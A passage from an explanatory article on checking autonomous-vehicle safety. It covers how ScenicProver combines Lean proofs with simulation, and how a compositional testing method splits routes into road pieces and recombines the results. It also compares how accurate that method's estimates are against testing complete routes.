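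The gain depends on how much the proofs cover. Here they covered 53% of the runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate fell by roughly half. If they covered 99%, the limit would fall by a factor of 100. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at 99.9% confidence would then take about 69,000 simulations without a failure instead of 6.9 million. At about 17 seconds per drone simulation, that is 13 days instead of more than three and a half years.

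The 99.81% holds only if the sensors and motors perform as assumed. If one sensor did not meet its guarantee in 0.5% of the runs that the proofs covered, and the drone failed each time, those failures alone would amount to 0.27% of all runs, more than the stated limit allows. A user can give a guarantee a probability below 100%, as Vin and colleagues did for the car's brakes, but they treated the drone's sensor guarantees as certain.

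Vin and colleagues made up these guarantees for their examples, which they describe as somewhat simplified. The car's sensors are also simplified. Each takes the true distance from the simulator and adds an error, so no neural network has to interpret an image. A manufacturer may not be willing to guarantee the accuracy of a learned perception system, and even if it did, someone would have to define the conditions in which the guarantee applied. The limits also apply only to the simulated system, because Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality for future work.

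Writing the proofs may now be less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a lot of time writing the proofs for the car by hand. For the drone, which was about as complex, they used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which took a few minutes. They didn't have to trust Claude Code, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs. A person still has to check that the contracts are right.

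### Testing a road in pieces

In October 2026, Pomalapally and colleagues published a method that divides up the journey, rather than dividing up the system as ScenicProver does. They added it to VerifAI as a prototype. They test a driving policy separately on a straight road, a bend, a junction and a roundabout, then combine the results to estimate how it would perform on a longer route. These four pieces can form 1,024 routes of five pieces each. Ordinary statistical model checking would need new simulations for every route, but this method can reuse the four sets of short runs.

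A car's state when it enters a junction depends on the kind of road it came from. Suppose half the junction tests start slowly and half start fast, and the policy passes 90% of the slow ones and 60% of the fast ones, for an average of 75%. If 80% of cars coming off a straight road enter the junction fast, that average is too high for them. Importance sampling corrects it by weighting each slow run by 0.4 and each fast run by 1.6, which lowers the estimate to 66%.

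Real states include position and heading as well as speed, and no two runs start in exactly the same state. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump at each observed state and adds the bumps into a smooth distribution. They get the weights by comparing the distribution at the end of one piece with the distribution at the start of the next.

Many requirements also depend on what happened earlier. One of the four in the study forbids more than one near-stop on the whole route. Suppose 70% of cars reach the junction without a near-stop and 20% with one, while the rest have already failed. If a car makes no near-stop in the junction 75% of the time and exactly one 20% of the time, the chance of passing is

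0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 81.5%

The full method does this calculation with separate weights for each group. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*. That version could handle only requirements that don't depend on the past.

### How accurate the combined estimates are

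Pomalapally and colleagues tested MetaDrive's own driving policy on all 28 pairings of seven routes with four requirements. Nobody had trained the policy to meet these requirements, which concern speed and steering, so the pass rates don't measure how safe it is.

Pomalapally and colleagues first compared estimates from 1,000 runs of each piece with estimates from 1,000 runs of each complete route. The two differed by 3.9 percentage points on average. The largest difference, 11.6 points, was on a route that continues with a bend, a junction and a roundabout in random order. Combining the results from the pieces gave an estimate of 42.6% for how often the car steers sharply for three steps in a row, compared with 31.0% from complete runs. They attribute this difference to a mismatch between the states in which cars left one piece and those in which the tests of the next piece began. Weights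 can't correct the mismatch when cars leave a piece in states that the next piece's tests never included.

Some of the errors overstate safety. Across the two safety rules and the five routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate of the chance of meeting the rule was higher than the estimate from complete runs in nine of ten cases. On one route, the combined estimate for the near-stop rule was 61.6%, compared with 53.8% from complete runs.

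The next experiment allowed 15 minutes of testing. The new method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, because the runs were shorter and each piece had its own 15 minutes. Its estimates differed from its own 1,000-run results by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the method that used complete runs. When both methods had the same total computing time, the differences were nearly the same, at 0.038 and 0.039.

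These figures show how quickly each method settles on an answer, not how close that answer is to the truth. Complete runs don't have to be stitched together, so the 1,000-run results from complete routes are a better yardstick for both. The published estimates allow that comparison for the 15-minute experiment:

| Routes | Pairs | Average error, complete runs | Average error, combined pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
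| Fixed order | 20 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Random choice or order | 8 | 0.089 | 0.040 |
| All | 28 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

By this measure the new method has no overall advantage in accuracy, even with more computing time. It is clearly better on the random routes, where complete runs were so slow that only 20 to 49 finished in 15 minutes, but worse on the fixed routes, where 460 to 2,347 finished in the same time. Its main benefit is reuse, which matters most to an engineer who wants quick answers about many routes during development.

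The method also assumes that the driving policy reacts only to the current state. Software that tracks a pedestrian over several seconds carries information from one piece of road into the next, and tests that start afresh at each piece lose that information. The method's result is an estimate without a confidence limit. A tester can calculate a limit for each set of short runs, but Pomalapally and colleagues don't derive one for the combined figure, which also depends on the estimated weights. For now, only ScenicProver gives a limit that could go into a safety argument.

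### What moves to proof and what stays with testing

In 2019 the group left proofs about components to others. ScenicProver uses a proof in place of simulation wherever one is available, and tests the rest. The parts that Vin and colleagues proved are a median, a speed limiter and a braking rule. All three are short pieces of code with exact definitions, and they resemble the hardware in Seshia's early work.

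The group has also become less resistant to specifying perception. "The measured distance is within 0.1 m of the true one" is a requirement for the perception system alone. It isn't written in terms of pixels, and the Scenic program, rather than a set of images, defines when it should hold. The drawback is that harmless errors count as failures. Compositional falsification avoided this in 2017 by running the complete system.

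Testing still handles everything that nobody can describe exactly, including black-box components, bad weather and the behaviour of other traffic. The top-level requirement still concerns the whole vehicle, as the group recommended in 2016.

If engineers fit new brakes, they can keep the proof about the braking filter. But they would have to repeat the perception tests, because the car would follow other vehicles at different distances and speeds, and the old 95.59% might no longer apply.

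Vin and colleagues plan to add methods for analysing neural networks. If a verifier could prove that a network estimates distance accurately in even a third of the conditions, ScenicProver could skip those conditions without relying on a manufacturer's promise. The verifier would still need a definition of the images the camera can record in those conditions.
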